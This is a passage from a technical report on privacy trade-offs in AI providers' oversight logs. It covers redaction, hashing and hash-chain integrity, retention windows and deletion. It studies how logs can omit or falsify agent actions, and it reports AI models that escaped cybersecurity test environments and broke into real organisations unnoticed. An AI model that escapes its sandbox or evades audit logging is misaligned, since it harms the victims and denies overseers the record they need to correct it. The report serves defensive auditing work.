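An offset record can reveal information even without the text. The two offsets of the cloud key give its length, and the type narrows down what it opens. This hardly helps anyone guess a random 40-character key, but length matters more for names. If only one member of a team of 12 has a three-letter surname, a three-character gap marked "person" identifies them. The type can be sensitive too, since an account with 30 records marked "health condition" evidently belongs to someone who discusses illness.

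A redacted item's position reveals more if the rest of the transcript is kept. A reader who sees "the surgeon on duty was" before a gap could identify the surgeon from the rota. Deleting the whole transcript and keeping only the records would prevent this, but with the text gone, the position 12,040 would at most show that the key appeared in the first third of the conversation.

Redaction tools differ in whether they reveal the length of the removed text. Atlassian covers redacted text with a bar whose length is unrelated to the original. Cisco's DefenseClaw, a security tool for AI agents, writes the length into the placeholder and adds a short hash for longer values, according to Cisco's *Redaction*. This gives an investigator more to compare but reveals more about the original text than Atlassian's bar does.

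### What to put in the gap

LangWatch, a monitoring supplier, redacts credentials at ingestion, before it stores the transcript. LangWatch's *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces* says the software looks for known key formats, then for strings shaped like a key, then for phrases such as "the admin password is". It replaces each credential with [SECRET]. A credential redacted at ingestion never enters the log, so neither a thief nor a court can get it from there. But LangWatch and the model provider still receive the credential, because redaction happens after the agent has sent it.

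A typed placeholder shows what kind of text is missing, and a number can show that the same value appears twice. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses placeholders such as [PERSON_1] so that a model reading a résumé can tell the applicant from a referee. But the software gives each distinct string its own number. "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes [PERSON_1] and "Andre" becomes [PERSON_2], so an investigator could count one person as two.

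A synthetic substitute is a realistic fake, such as an invented key in the same format as the original. Software can still read commands and web addresses that contain these substitutes, but a fake key could mislead an investigator into trying to cancel a key that never existed. To address this, Atlassian adds "redacted-" to the fakes in its customer-support files, according to its *Redacting data in support zip*. It also replaces each original value with the same fake throughout a set of files, so that staff can still connect events.

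### The SlotGuard experiments

Xia and Park's SlotGuard redacts data on the user's machine before it reaches the provider. It replaces keys with fakes and hides only the sensitive parts of file paths, so the paths still show which folder a document is in and whether it is a PDF. When the model's output includes a command to run, SlotGuard restores the real values locally. This is a pointer design, and the table linking fakes to originals stays on the user's machine.

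Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 invented sessions. Typed placeholders left 23.5% of them exposed, and so did fakes alone. The failures were the 200 keys that appeared in pieces, which a reader could put back together. SlotGuard exposed none, because it also keeps a record of each protected value and looks for fragments and altered forms of it later in the session. The fakes themselves did not reduce the number of exposed keys. Their main benefit was that agents could carry on working, as a test with 200 tasks showed:

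| Model | Original text | Generic markers | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

These success rates matter if the redaction happens before the model reads the text. A provider that redacts only the stored copy can use plain markers, since the agent has already finished its work. But the real key then passes through the provider's systems, where an engineering log might record it.

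The test found no leaks among 852 credentials, but the privacy result is still uncertain. Xia and Park chose the key formats themselves and did not test whether an attacker could reconstruct hidden values from context. In a separate set of 24 awkward inputs, SlotGuard failed to block one, the path to an administrator's private login key. Even if the 852 credentials were a random sample of real ones, the result would be statistically compatible with a true leak rate of about 0.35%.

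SlotGuard also changes its identifiers for paths and server names every session, so neither a thief nor the provider can easily tell whether the same server appeared in several sessions.

### How many secrets detectors miss

All these methods depend on a detector finding the sensitive text. Suppose 2% of the imaginary provider's million daily transcripts contain one live key each. That rate is well above those measured in chats and security sessions, but it could be realistic for coding agents. Over 30 days the store would receive 600,000 keys, and a detector that found 99% of them would leave 6,000 in the log.

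Whether a detector can reach 99% depends heavily on the test:

| Study | Test material | Detector | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yashwant and colleagues | 900 personal details in invented résumés | Text patterns and the applicant's name | 88.9% |
| Yashwant and colleagues | The same details | The same, plus a model that recognises names | 100% |
| de Bourcy and colleagues | Credentials in program code | Privacy Filter | 96.5% of tokens |
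| de Bourcy and colleagues | Secrets after a clue such as "my password is" | Privacy Filter | 70.8% |
| de Bourcy and colleagues | Secrets with no clue | Privacy Filter | 36.1% |

The perfect score comes from an easy test. All the résumés had the same layout and contained only five different referees' names. The pattern-based detector missed all five because it had no list to compare them with.

Real exposed credentials are harder to find. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 of them from live web applications. TruffleHog, a widely used scanner, found 36.6%, and the best, SecretSifter, found 77.8%. At those rates, TruffleHog would miss about 380,000 of the provider's 600,000 keys, and SecretSifter would miss about 133,000. Transcripts may be easier to scan than websites, which often compress their code in ways that confuse scanners. But command output is also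 messy, and a detector's score on tidy examples is a poor guide to how well it handles such output.

A small flaw in one rule can keep a scanner's detection rate below 99%. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) examined a scanner she had written herself. Its rule for keys to SendGrid, an email service, required a word boundary after the key, a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character. There is no such boundary when the key ends in a hyphen and a quotation mark follows, so the scanner reports nothing. The last character is equally likely to be any of 64, so the scanner missed one key in 64, or about 1.6%. Her first repair fixed the hyphen problem but broke two rules in another case.

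Redaction is more likely to leave a key exposed when the key appears many times. If a key appears ten times in a transcript and the detector has an independent 99% chance of catching each copy, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. To reduce this risk, software that has found one copy can search for the same string everywhere else. Yashwant and colleagues do this with the applicant's name, which their system knows in advance.

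Speed should not be a serious obstacle. The fastest of their detectors that found everything took about 13 milliseconds to process a 523-character résumé on an ordinary processor. If the time grows in proportion to length, a 40,000-character transcript would take about a second, and a dozen processor cores could handle a million transcripts a day.

A company could lower the detector's threshold to catch more sensitive text, but it would then remove more harmless text too. In program code, about a quarter of the tokens that Privacy Filter marked as secret were not labelled as secrets in the test data. LangWatch considers excessive redaction as serious a bug as a leak and leaves ordinary identifiers readable. An investigator may need those identifiers to establish which version of a program an agent changed.

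A company can also correct a missed key more easily than a mistaken redaction. The key is still in the stored transcript, so a better detector can find it later, though this only helps if nobody has stolen the log by then. If the company has deleted the originals, it cannot restore harmless text that a detector removed.

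## Hashing transcripts

A company that removes a passage from its logs can leave a hash in its place. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and the same data always gives the same value. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). Its result for the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its result for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The only known practical way to recover the word from the result is to hash guesses until one matches.

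Hashes have three uses in logs. They help a company recognise content it already knows about. If the hospital learns that a thief is selling its cloud key, the provider can hash the key and search its logs for the hash without having stored the key itself. Hashes also link repeated values, because two redactions with the same hash must have replaced the same text. Finally, they can prove that a transcript has not changed, if its hash today matches one recorded earlier.

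### Guessing the input

How well a hash hides its input depends on how many inputs are possible. The hospital's cloud key has 40 random characters. If each is one of 62 letters and digits, there are about 5 × 10⁷¹ possible keys. The patient's identity number has nine digits, so there are only a billion possibilities.

Specops' *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?* reports that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, computed about 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second. At that speed, it could try every nine-digit number in about 0.04 seconds, but would need more than 10⁵³ years to try every key. A thief would not need special equipment, since the card was nearly twice as fast as Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that costs over $30,000.

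This weakness is well known. Ed Felten, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote in 2012 that a computer could reverse the hash of a Social Security number, which also has nine digits, in "less time than it takes you to get a cup of coffee". The FTC's *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) shortens the estimate to seconds.

Guessing a hashed value is also easier when the attacker knows what kind of value it is. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned companies about such risks in their *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019). Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing for Data Pseudonymization* describes their example, in which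 a thief knows that the hashes represent phone numbers from one Spanish operator. Offset records and typed placeholders give an attacker the same kind of clue.

Some products keep only the beginning of a hash, known as a fingerprint. *What the Model Never Sees* (Asan, 2026) describes how the monitoring company Edge Delta replaces each secret with a placeholder showing its type and the first eight digits of its SHA-256 hash. An AI agent investigating a fault can then see that the same key appears in a deployment log and an error message. Asan writes that eight digits "are not something you reverse". That is true of a random key, but the product treats Social Security numbers the same way.

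An eight-digit hexadecimal fingerprint has 16⁸, or about 4.29 billion, possible values. Suppose a thief hashes all one billion nine-digit numbers and keeps those that match the fingerprint. The true number always matches. Each of the others has one chance in 4.29 billion of matching, so the expected number of false matches is 1 ÷ 4.29, or about 0.23. The true number would be the only match in roughly 79% of cases.

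A short fingerprint protects better when there are more candidates. A 16-digit card number has about 10¹⁵ possible values, allowing for its check digit, and about 233,000 of them would match any given fingerprint. But a thief who knew the first six digits, which identify the issuer, would have only a billion candidates to check.

Short fingerprints also cause accidental collisions, in which two different values share a fingerprint. The chance of at least one collision reaches 50% at about 77,000 random values. If all 600,000 keys in the redaction example were different, about 42 pairs would collide. An investigator might wrongly conclude from one of these pairs that two hospitals had used the same key. Keeping all 64 digits makes accidental collisions practically impossible.

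Hashing a whole prompt or transcript can fail too. In the forum thread *How do you log LLM API calls without storing user prompts?*, a developer proposes logging a hash of each prompt, and another user replies that anyone could test it against a dictionary of likely prompts. A long transcript is much harder to guess, unless the company stores a redacted copy next to a hash of the original. If the patient's number were the only redaction in the hospital transcript, a thief could fill in each possible number and hash all 40,000 characters each time. Assuming hashing time grows in proportion to length, one graphics card could try every number in under half a minute. If the random cloud key were also redacted, this attack would fail because the thief would have to guess both.

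### Salts, keys and rotation

A salt is a random value that software adds to the input before hashing and usually stores beside the hash. If each record has a new salt, the same patient number gives a different hash every time, so nobody can link two records by comparing hashes. A thief also can't hash the billion numbers once and look up every record in the resulting list. But if the thief has the salts, cracking 600,000 records one by one would take the graphics card only about six hours.

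A slower hash function makes guessing take longer. In Specops' tests, the same card made about 305,000 guesses a second against bcrypt, a function designed to be slow. At that rate, trying a billion guesses against each of 600,000 salted records would take 62 years, but a thief interested in one particular patient would still need only about an hour.

A keyed hash also depends on a secret key, so a thief who has the log but not the key cannot test guesses. The custodian and anyone else who obtains the key still can. The reply in the forum thread recommends keyed hashes only where a company needs to detect duplicates, and then with a protected key, limited retention and restricted access. Otherwise, it suggests giving each request a random ID and storing no fingerprint.

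The choice of key also determines which records the provider can link. If the provider used one key for all customers, it could notice the same stolen credential at five organisations. Using a separate key for each customer would prevent this, but a thief who stole one key could attack only that customer's records.

Key rotation, or changing the key on a schedule, limits how long an account's requests can be linked. Suppose the provider replaces account names in its logs with keyed hashes and changes the key every Sunday night. In the earlier example of three requests about a hospital's network, the Monday and Thursday requests would still share a hash, but the following Tuesday's request would seem to come from a different account. A detector that compares a month of sessions needs a key that lasts at least a month, or an overlap period when the software computes hashes with both the old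 and new keys.

| What the log holds for a patient's number | Can a thief with only the log test guesses? | Do two records of the same number match? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Yes, all records at once | Yes, even across companies |
| Hash with a new salt each time, stored beside it | Yes, one record at a time | No |
| Keyed hash, one lasting key | No | Yes |
| Keyed hash, key changed monthly | No | Only within the same month |

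### When the text is slightly different

Exact matching suits credentials because a key works only if every character is right, but the software must hash the same characters each time. If one detector includes the quotation mark after a key and another does not, the hashes will not match. Escape characters that a log format adds to the key also prevent a match.

Exact matching is almost useless for the hazardous passage because a model rarely writes 2,400 characters the same way twice, and a user can avoid a match by changing a comma.

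Software can recognise a slightly changed passage by hashing overlapping pieces of it. A passage of 400 words contains 393 overlapping runs of eight words. Changing one word alters at most eight of these, so at least 385 still match. But overlapping hashes also make the text far easier to guess. A thief who knows seven consecutive words can try every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary as the eighth, which takes the graphics card about two microseconds. The recovered word then helps to find the next, so the thief could reconstruct the passage one word at a time. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

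A similarity hash gives similar results for similar inputs, so changing a few words might alter only a few of its bits. Companies use these hashes to recognise known abuse images, because resizing a picture would defeat an exact match. However, a thief could use a similarity hash to see how close a guess at the original text is, and improve the guess step by step. An ordinary hash shows only whether a guess is right.

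Embeddings, which the TwinGate detector uses to group related requests, can match two passages that express the same idea in different words, but they also leak the most information about the original text. A thief could compare them with embeddings of known texts to learn which users discuss illness, and models trained to reverse embeddings can often reconstruct much of a short text. A company that deletes transcripts but keeps their embeddings should therefore protect the embeddings almost as carefully as the text.

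### How regulators treat hashed personal data

FTC staff warn companies not to claim that hashing makes personal information anonymous. In 2015, the FTC brought a case against Nomi, which tracked shoppers by their devices' MAC addresses, the numbers that identify devices on a network. Nomi stored only hashes of these addresses, but the FTC objected that each hash was "still a persistent unique identifier". In a later case, the FTC alleged that the counselling service BetterHelp had sent hashed email addresses to Facebook knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target advertisements.

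The Nomi case matters more for oversight logs, because the FTC's objection did not depend on anyone reversing a hash. A provider that uses one lasting hash to follow a user through months of transcripts does something similar to Nomi, even if its key is strong. FTC staff warn against claiming that hashed data is anonymous, but they acknowledge that hash functions have valid security uses.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, treats most such hashes as pseudonyms. Its *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) describes pseudonyms as a useful safeguard against unauthorised access. But SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025) explains that pseudonymised data remains personal if someone could use additional information to link it to a person.

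The blockchain guidelines in EDPB (2026) apply this to salted and keyed hashes, and add that plain hashes generally give too little protection on a public blockchain. If a company deletes the key or the salt, the hash should no longer be linkable to the original data, as long as neither has leaked and nobody has broken the algorithm. A provider could make old log entries unlinkable this way without rewriting them.

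Whether a hash counts as personal data can also depend on who holds it. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) follows a ruling by the EU's top court in *EDPS v SRB*. Suppose the hospital sends keyed hashes of patient numbers to an outside organisation but keeps the key. An independent research institute with no realistic way to identify the patients might hold anonymous data. A monitoring supplier working on the hospital's behalf would hold personal data, because the draft assesses such a supplier's data from the hospital's perspective, and the hospital knows who its patients are. The draft also counts people as identified if a recipient uses pseudonyms to tell them apart and treat them differently, as an advertising company does when it profiles visitors to several websites.

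These rules may change. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The European Commission has also proposed redefining personal data in line with the court's ruling, but the National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the EDPS objected to the Commission's approach in February 2026.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

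A single hash can show that one transcript is unchanged. To protect a whole log, software can link its entries in a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls what agents may do and logs each decision. It computes the hash of each entry from the previous entry's hash, the entry's number and its content. For the third entry:

h₃ = SHA-256(h₂, 3, content of entry 3)

If someone later edits entry 1, its hash no longer matches its content. Recomputing that hash breaks the link to entry 2, so the editor would also have to recompute every later hash in the log.

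But an intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash, and the new chain will look valid. Cutting entries off the end is even easier because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) notes of a screening system for genome design, the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. To detect either change, someone outside the intruder's control must hold the latest hash and the number of entries. The visitors who had full control of DeepSeek's open database could have rewritten a chain kept there, but not a copy of its latest hash held by another company.

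The same problem arises if the custodian of the log is the party under suspicion. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders must still trust the operator when a log is kept within the operator's own systems. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes the same point about AWS's CloudTrail, an audit log with built-in integrity checks. Customers must trust AWS to run the checks, so the checks don't help in a dispute with AWS.

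A Merkle tree lets someone check one record without reading the whole log. For four transcripts, A, B, C and D, the software hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs (A with B, C with D), and finally hashes the two pair values together to produce the root. To prove that C is in the tree, the company supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The checker calculates the root from these and compares it with the published one.

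For the imaginary provider's million daily transcripts, the checker would need 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes, because the number of values halves at each level. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took 3 kilobytes. The provider could publish a 32-byte root every day without revealing any conversations.

These methods are decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them from early work on digital timestamps to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. NovaFabric itself seals the record of an entire agent session with a signature and a timestamp from an outside authority.

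Conversations are harder to seal than certificates because users edit prompts, regenerate answers and delete chats. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each version of a conversation its own hash chain. A Merkle tree combines the versions, and another combines all the conversations in an account. The user and the provider both sign the root of the account's tree, so neither can secretly replace it alone. If the user deletes a conversation, a marker replaces it in the tree and preserves a cryptographic trace of it. This added about 190 bytes, or 0.9%, to 21 kilobytes of text.

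Logging every step of an agent's work takes more time and storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends records that hold a pointer to the content and a hash of it, and cites measurements of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for a hash-chained log. At that size, the records of 80 events would be less sensitive than the hospital's whole transcript but would take up as much space.

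### Keeping a hash after deleting the text

If the provider deletes the hospital transcript but keeps its hash, it can still check a copy that someone else produces. The developer's laptop may hold the same 40,000 characters, and a matching hash would show that nobody had altered them since the provider recorded the hash. The match must be exact, so a genuine copy would fail if a program had changed its line endings. If no copy survives, the provider cannot recover the text from the hash.

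If a system keeps a plain hash of deleted content, a thief can guess at the content and check whether each guess produces the same hash. The aiAuthZ system erases old content but keeps its hash chain, which can still be verified because it covers hashes of the content. *aiAuthZ* describes the erased content as unrecoverable. But if those hashes are plain, a thief could still recover an entry that contained only a patient's number.

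A commitment avoids this problem. The software adds a nonce, a long random value used only once, to the text and hashes the two together:

commitment = SHA-256(nonce, text)

The provider can publish the commitment immediately and keep the nonce secret. To prove later what the text was, it reveals the text and the nonce, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The provider can't substitute a different text, because finding one that gives the same hash is practically impossible. While the nonce is secret, outsiders can't test guesses about the text, because they would have to guess the nonce too. This also protects other users when the provider proves that a transcript is in a Merkle tree, since the proof includes the hash of a neighbouring transcript.

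If the provider destroys the nonce with the text, nobody can use the commitment to recognise the text again, whether to verify a copy or to test guesses. The EDPB calls a commitment "useless" at that point, though it is referring to a stricter, "perfectly hiding" type. If the provider keeps the nonce, it can verify a copy from the developer's laptop, but a thief who steals the nonce can test guesses against the commitment.

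### What a valid chain can leave out

A hash chain protects only what the software put into it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with aider, a coding agent. They changed its harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log, to leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and to add a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

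Logs can also be incomplete without tampering. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, another coding agent, unmodified. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the log omitted tool calls the model had made, because the harness had rejected the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

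To detect altered logs, they kept a second record, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. By comparing the two records, they detected 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier set, the best AI reviewer noticed only about half of the alterations from the harness's log alone.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that stronger signatures cannot show that a log is complete. If an agent sends three approved emails and logs them all, its signed log is the same as if it had also sent an unapproved fourth email and left it out. No test of the log alone can tell these two cases apart. A mail server run by another team could reveal the fourth email, but an auditor still might not know whether the agent sent it or a person used the same account. According to Zhao, a draft internet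 standard for agents already requires tamper-evident audit records, but the proof shows that a log could meet that requirement and still be incomplete.

A second record can add to the privacy problem if it contains another full copy of the conversation. Zhao recommends that the second record hold only the fields an auditor needs, with limits on access and retention. In Zhao's example, the mail server records the recipient and a hash of each attachment. An auditor can check that the agent sent the approved file by comparing this hash with the one in the agent's log, so the mail server does not have to keep the file.

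## Retention limits

Redaction and hashing depend on software that recognises sensitive text. A retention limit does not, because the company deletes everything after a set period, including the keys its detectors missed. If a provider stores λ transcripts a day and keeps each one for W days, the number it holds at any moment is:

N = λ × W

A provider that collects a million transcripts a day and keeps each for 30 days holds 30 million. A thief who copies the store once takes all of them, and one who stays for B days and keeps copying takes about λ × (W + B), where λ is the number of transcripts collected per day and W is the retention window in days. If customers double their use, the provider will hold 60 million transcripts under the same policy.

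### Separate windows for flagged text

Under tiered retention, a provider keeps flagged transcripts longer than the rest. The imaginary provider keeps them for two years, which gives it a store of 730,000 flagged transcripts, about 2.4% of all the transcripts it holds. This store contains nearly all the hazardous completions, but most of the credentials are in the larger store of unflagged transcripts.

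The table shows what the provider would remove by halving each window. It uses the earlier figures for hazardous completions and assumes that 0.46% of all transcripts contain a credential, the rate Mayoral-Vilches found in prompts from security agents.

| Change | Transcripts removed | With a hazardous completion | With a credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary window cut from 30 days to 15 | 15 million | 165 | 69,000 |
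| Flagged window cut from two years to one | 365,000 | 36,500 | 1,700 |

A provider should first shorten the retention period for ordinary transcripts if its main concern is leaked credentials, or for flagged transcripts if its main concern is leaked hazardous completions.

Anthropic has extended how long it can keep flagged transcripts. An older page, *Data input controls and audit*, gives a retention period of 90 days for business customers' prompts that might break the company's rules. Anthropic now allows itself up to two years. At 1,000 flags a day, it would hold up to 730,000 transcripts, compared with 90,000 under the old rule.

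Reviewing flagged transcripts quickly could shrink the store without shortening the retention window. In the earlier example, 900 of each day's 1,000 flagged transcripts contain no hazardous completion. If reviewers cleared those within 30 days and the provider then deleted them, the store would fall to 100,000 transcripts. It would still contain 73,000 hazardous completions, but far fewer conversations from people who had done nothing wrong. However, some of the 900 would be harmful requests that the model refused, and an investigator might want to keep those.

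Tiered retention helps only with misuse that a person or an automated system has already detected. If the user who asked three questions about a hospital's network had spaced them 20 days apart, none would have triggered a flag, and the provider would have deleted the first question ten days before receiving the third. When a provider publishes its retention window, a patient attacker can time questions this way.

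### How late discovery destroys evidence

If nobody discovers an incident within the window, the text is gone when investigators need it. To estimate how often this happens, suppose that discovery delays follow an exponential distribution. This means that an undiscovered incident has the same chance of coming to light each day, however old it is. If half of all incidents surface within m days, the share still undiscovered after W days is:

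(1/2)^(W/m)

If the median delay before an incident surfaces is ten days, and half of the remaining incidents surface in each further ten days, 12.5% surface after a 30-day retention window has closed and 1.6% after a 60-day window. If the median delay is 30 days, half of all incidents surface after a 30-day window has closed.

In this model, the share of cases lost depends only on the ratio of W to m, so halving the median delay reduces losses as much as doubling the window. A provider that cut its median delay from ten days to five could keep its 30-day window and lose only 1.6% of cases. It would hold 30 million transcripts, compared with 60 million if it doubled the window to 60 days.

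The model also implies that each extra day of storage preserves evidence in fewer additional incidents than the day before. With a ten-day median, extending the window from 30 days to 31 saves the evidence in another 0.8% of incidents, while extending it from 60 to 61 saves it in another 0.1%. Either extension adds a million transcripts to what a thief could take.

### Delays in ordinary security incidents

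Security firms measure dwell time, which is how long an intruder has access to a network before being discovered. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, gives a median of 14 days for the attacks it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs. These North Korean workers resemble the false job applicants that Brown and colleagues mention as users of language models.

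Applying the exponential formula to these medians gives the following shares of incidents discovered too late:

| Median delay | 30-day window | 60-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 14 days (all Mandiant cases) | 23% | 5% | 1% |
| 30 days | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 122 days (espionage, North Korean IT workers) | 84% | 71% | 60% |

Another study, of 602 breached organisations, found much longer delays (IBM, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, 2026). The organisations took a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and 64 more to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). If delays followed an exponential distribution, Mandiant's median of 14 days would imply a mean of about 20. Differences between the two samples may explain much of the gap, but a few very long delays can also pull a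 mean far above the median.

The exponential model is least accurate for those long delays. Suppose that 80% of incidents have a median delay of 7 days and the other 20% have a median of 122 days. The overall median is just under ten days, so the exponential model predicts that 1.6% of incidents will surface after 60 days, but in this mixture 14% do. To reduce that share to 1.6%, the provider would have to keep transcripts for about 450 days and would hold 450 million of them.

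A retention limit also deletes the earliest records of a long attack first. If a campaign lasts 20 days and the provider discovers it 15 days after it ends, a 30-day limit will already have deleted the records of the first five days. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes the same problem with BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives intruders lasting access to a network. Victims took nearly 400 days to find it, so those with the standard 90 days of logs could not tell how the intruders had got in. He recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days, but his advice mainly concerns records from network equipment and administrative systems, which usually reveal much less about people than transcripts do.

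### Delays in discovering AI incidents

The best-documented AI cases come from Anthropic's own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 stored runs of its cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Within two days it found three in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April, at least 85 days earlier. Neither of the two victims Anthropic could reach had noticed the break-in.

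That search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, between six and eight months after it happened in January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Anthropic reports that the wider search found no further cases of similar severity. A 30-day limit on test records would have destroyed the evidence of the January incident and at least the earliest of the others.

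This is strong evidence for keeping a company's own test records for many months, but weaker evidence for keeping customers' conversations that long. Test records contain far less about ordinary users, but they can still be sensitive. Some runs extracted a real company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of its live data, and the transcripts probably contain at least part of this. Anthropic also acknowledges that monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Earlier detection might have made such old transcripts unnecessary.

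Less is known about how long it takes to detect customers misusing a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That is how long they used the key, not how long Anthropic took to notice. Under a 30-day limit, investigators would have had about nine days after the last use to recover the whole sequence before the first transcripts were deleted. In another case, intruders needed about three hours to get from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. The transcripts of such a fast attack would expire within hours of each other, so an investigator would find either all of them or none.

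All these figures leave out incidents that nobody discovered. Retention policy can also distort the figures. A company that finds misuse by rereading transcripts cannot find misuse older than the transcripts it keeps. If it keeps them for 30 days, nearly all its recorded detection delays will be under 30 days, and it might wrongly conclude that 30 days is long enough.

### What the main providers keep

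Retention periods for ordinary text vary widely, even within one company. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives a period of 55 days for the Gemini API. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) gives a default of 18 months for the consumer app, which users can change to 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. A service that stored a million transcripts a day would hold 55 million with a 55-day limit and about 550 million with an 18-month limit.

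OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) sets no fixed retention period for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI keeps until the user deletes them. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company extended its 30-day retention rule to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Some business customers can avoid this rule under the enterprise terms that Anthropic changed that year.

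| Provider and service | Ordinary text | Flagged or reviewed text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| OpenAI, consumer accounts in Europe | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | No stated limit for banned accounts or content |
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, consumer accounts | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
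| Anthropic, covered models | At least 30 days | Longer during a safety investigation |
| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period |
| Google, Gemini app | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity | Up to 3 years after human review |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | No storage for abuse monitoring | Up to 90 days |
| Microsoft, Foundry | No storage for automated review | Samples for human review, no stated period |

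Some of these periods are defaults rather than maximums because there are exceptions. OpenAI can keep API text beyond 30 days when "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or other people, and it doesn't say for how long. Retention can also depend on the contract. By default, Google Cloud exempts customers who have signed its Cloud Master Agreement from the 90-day logging.

The Tumbler Ridge attack is a good argument for an open-ended exception. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account about eight months earlier, so a 30-day limit on keeping banned users' text could have left investigators without the attacker's conversations. A fixed maximum with documented extensions for individual cases would also preserve such evidence, and would give users a date by which the company must either delete their text or justify keeping it.

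### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting the main copy of a transcript often leaves other copies, most obviously in backups. Suppose the provider makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 90 days. A transcript deleted on day 30 would stay in the last backup made before its deletion until day 120. A thief who reached the backups could then find up to 120 million transcripts, four times as many as the official 30-day limit implies.

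Deleting data from some backups is hard. Mandiant found that ransomware groups now seek out and destroy backups so that victims cannot recover without paying. Kutscher therefore recommends immutable storage, which nobody can change until a set date. This is sensible protection against ransomware, but it also prevents the company from deleting a single patient's record before that date.

Human review creates more copies. Google disconnects Gemini chats from the user's account before sending them to reviewers at outside firms. This protects the user from a curious reviewer, but Google then no longer knows whose chats they are. Even if the user later deletes their history, the reviewed chats remain for up to three years.

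Classifier scores and other data derived from conversations can also be kept longer than the text. If the imaginary provider kept classifier scores for seven years, as Anthropic may, it would accumulate scores for about 2.6 million conversations. It would no longer have the text of most of them, so nobody could check whether their scores were false alarms.

Google Cloud may turn logged prompts and answers from one restricted model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), into "anonymized shingles". Shingles are usually short overlapping runs of text. Depending on how Google makes them, a thief might be able to rebuild passages from them, as with overlapping hashes.

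Training has the most lasting effect. If a user allows training and later deletes a chat, Anthropic will not use it for future models, but the chat stays in training runs already in progress and in models already trained. The company cannot delete one conversation from a finished model like a file. Most single conversations probably leave little that anyone could extract, although a key that appears many times in the training data is more likely to be extractable.

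Other traces are small or brief. OpenAI keeps a record of each erasure request to prove that it complied. When it caches a prompt to speed up later requests, it may store encrypted numbers that the model computed from the text. It may keep these for up to 24 hours, even under zero data retention.

### Deletion by destroying a key

A company can make old backups unreadable without finding and erasing every copy. It encrypts the transcripts and later destroys the encryption key, a method known as crypto-shredding. The imaginary provider could do this as follows:

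1. Each day, it generates a new random 256-bit key.
2. It encrypts that day's transcripts with the key before writing them to disk or copying them to a backup.
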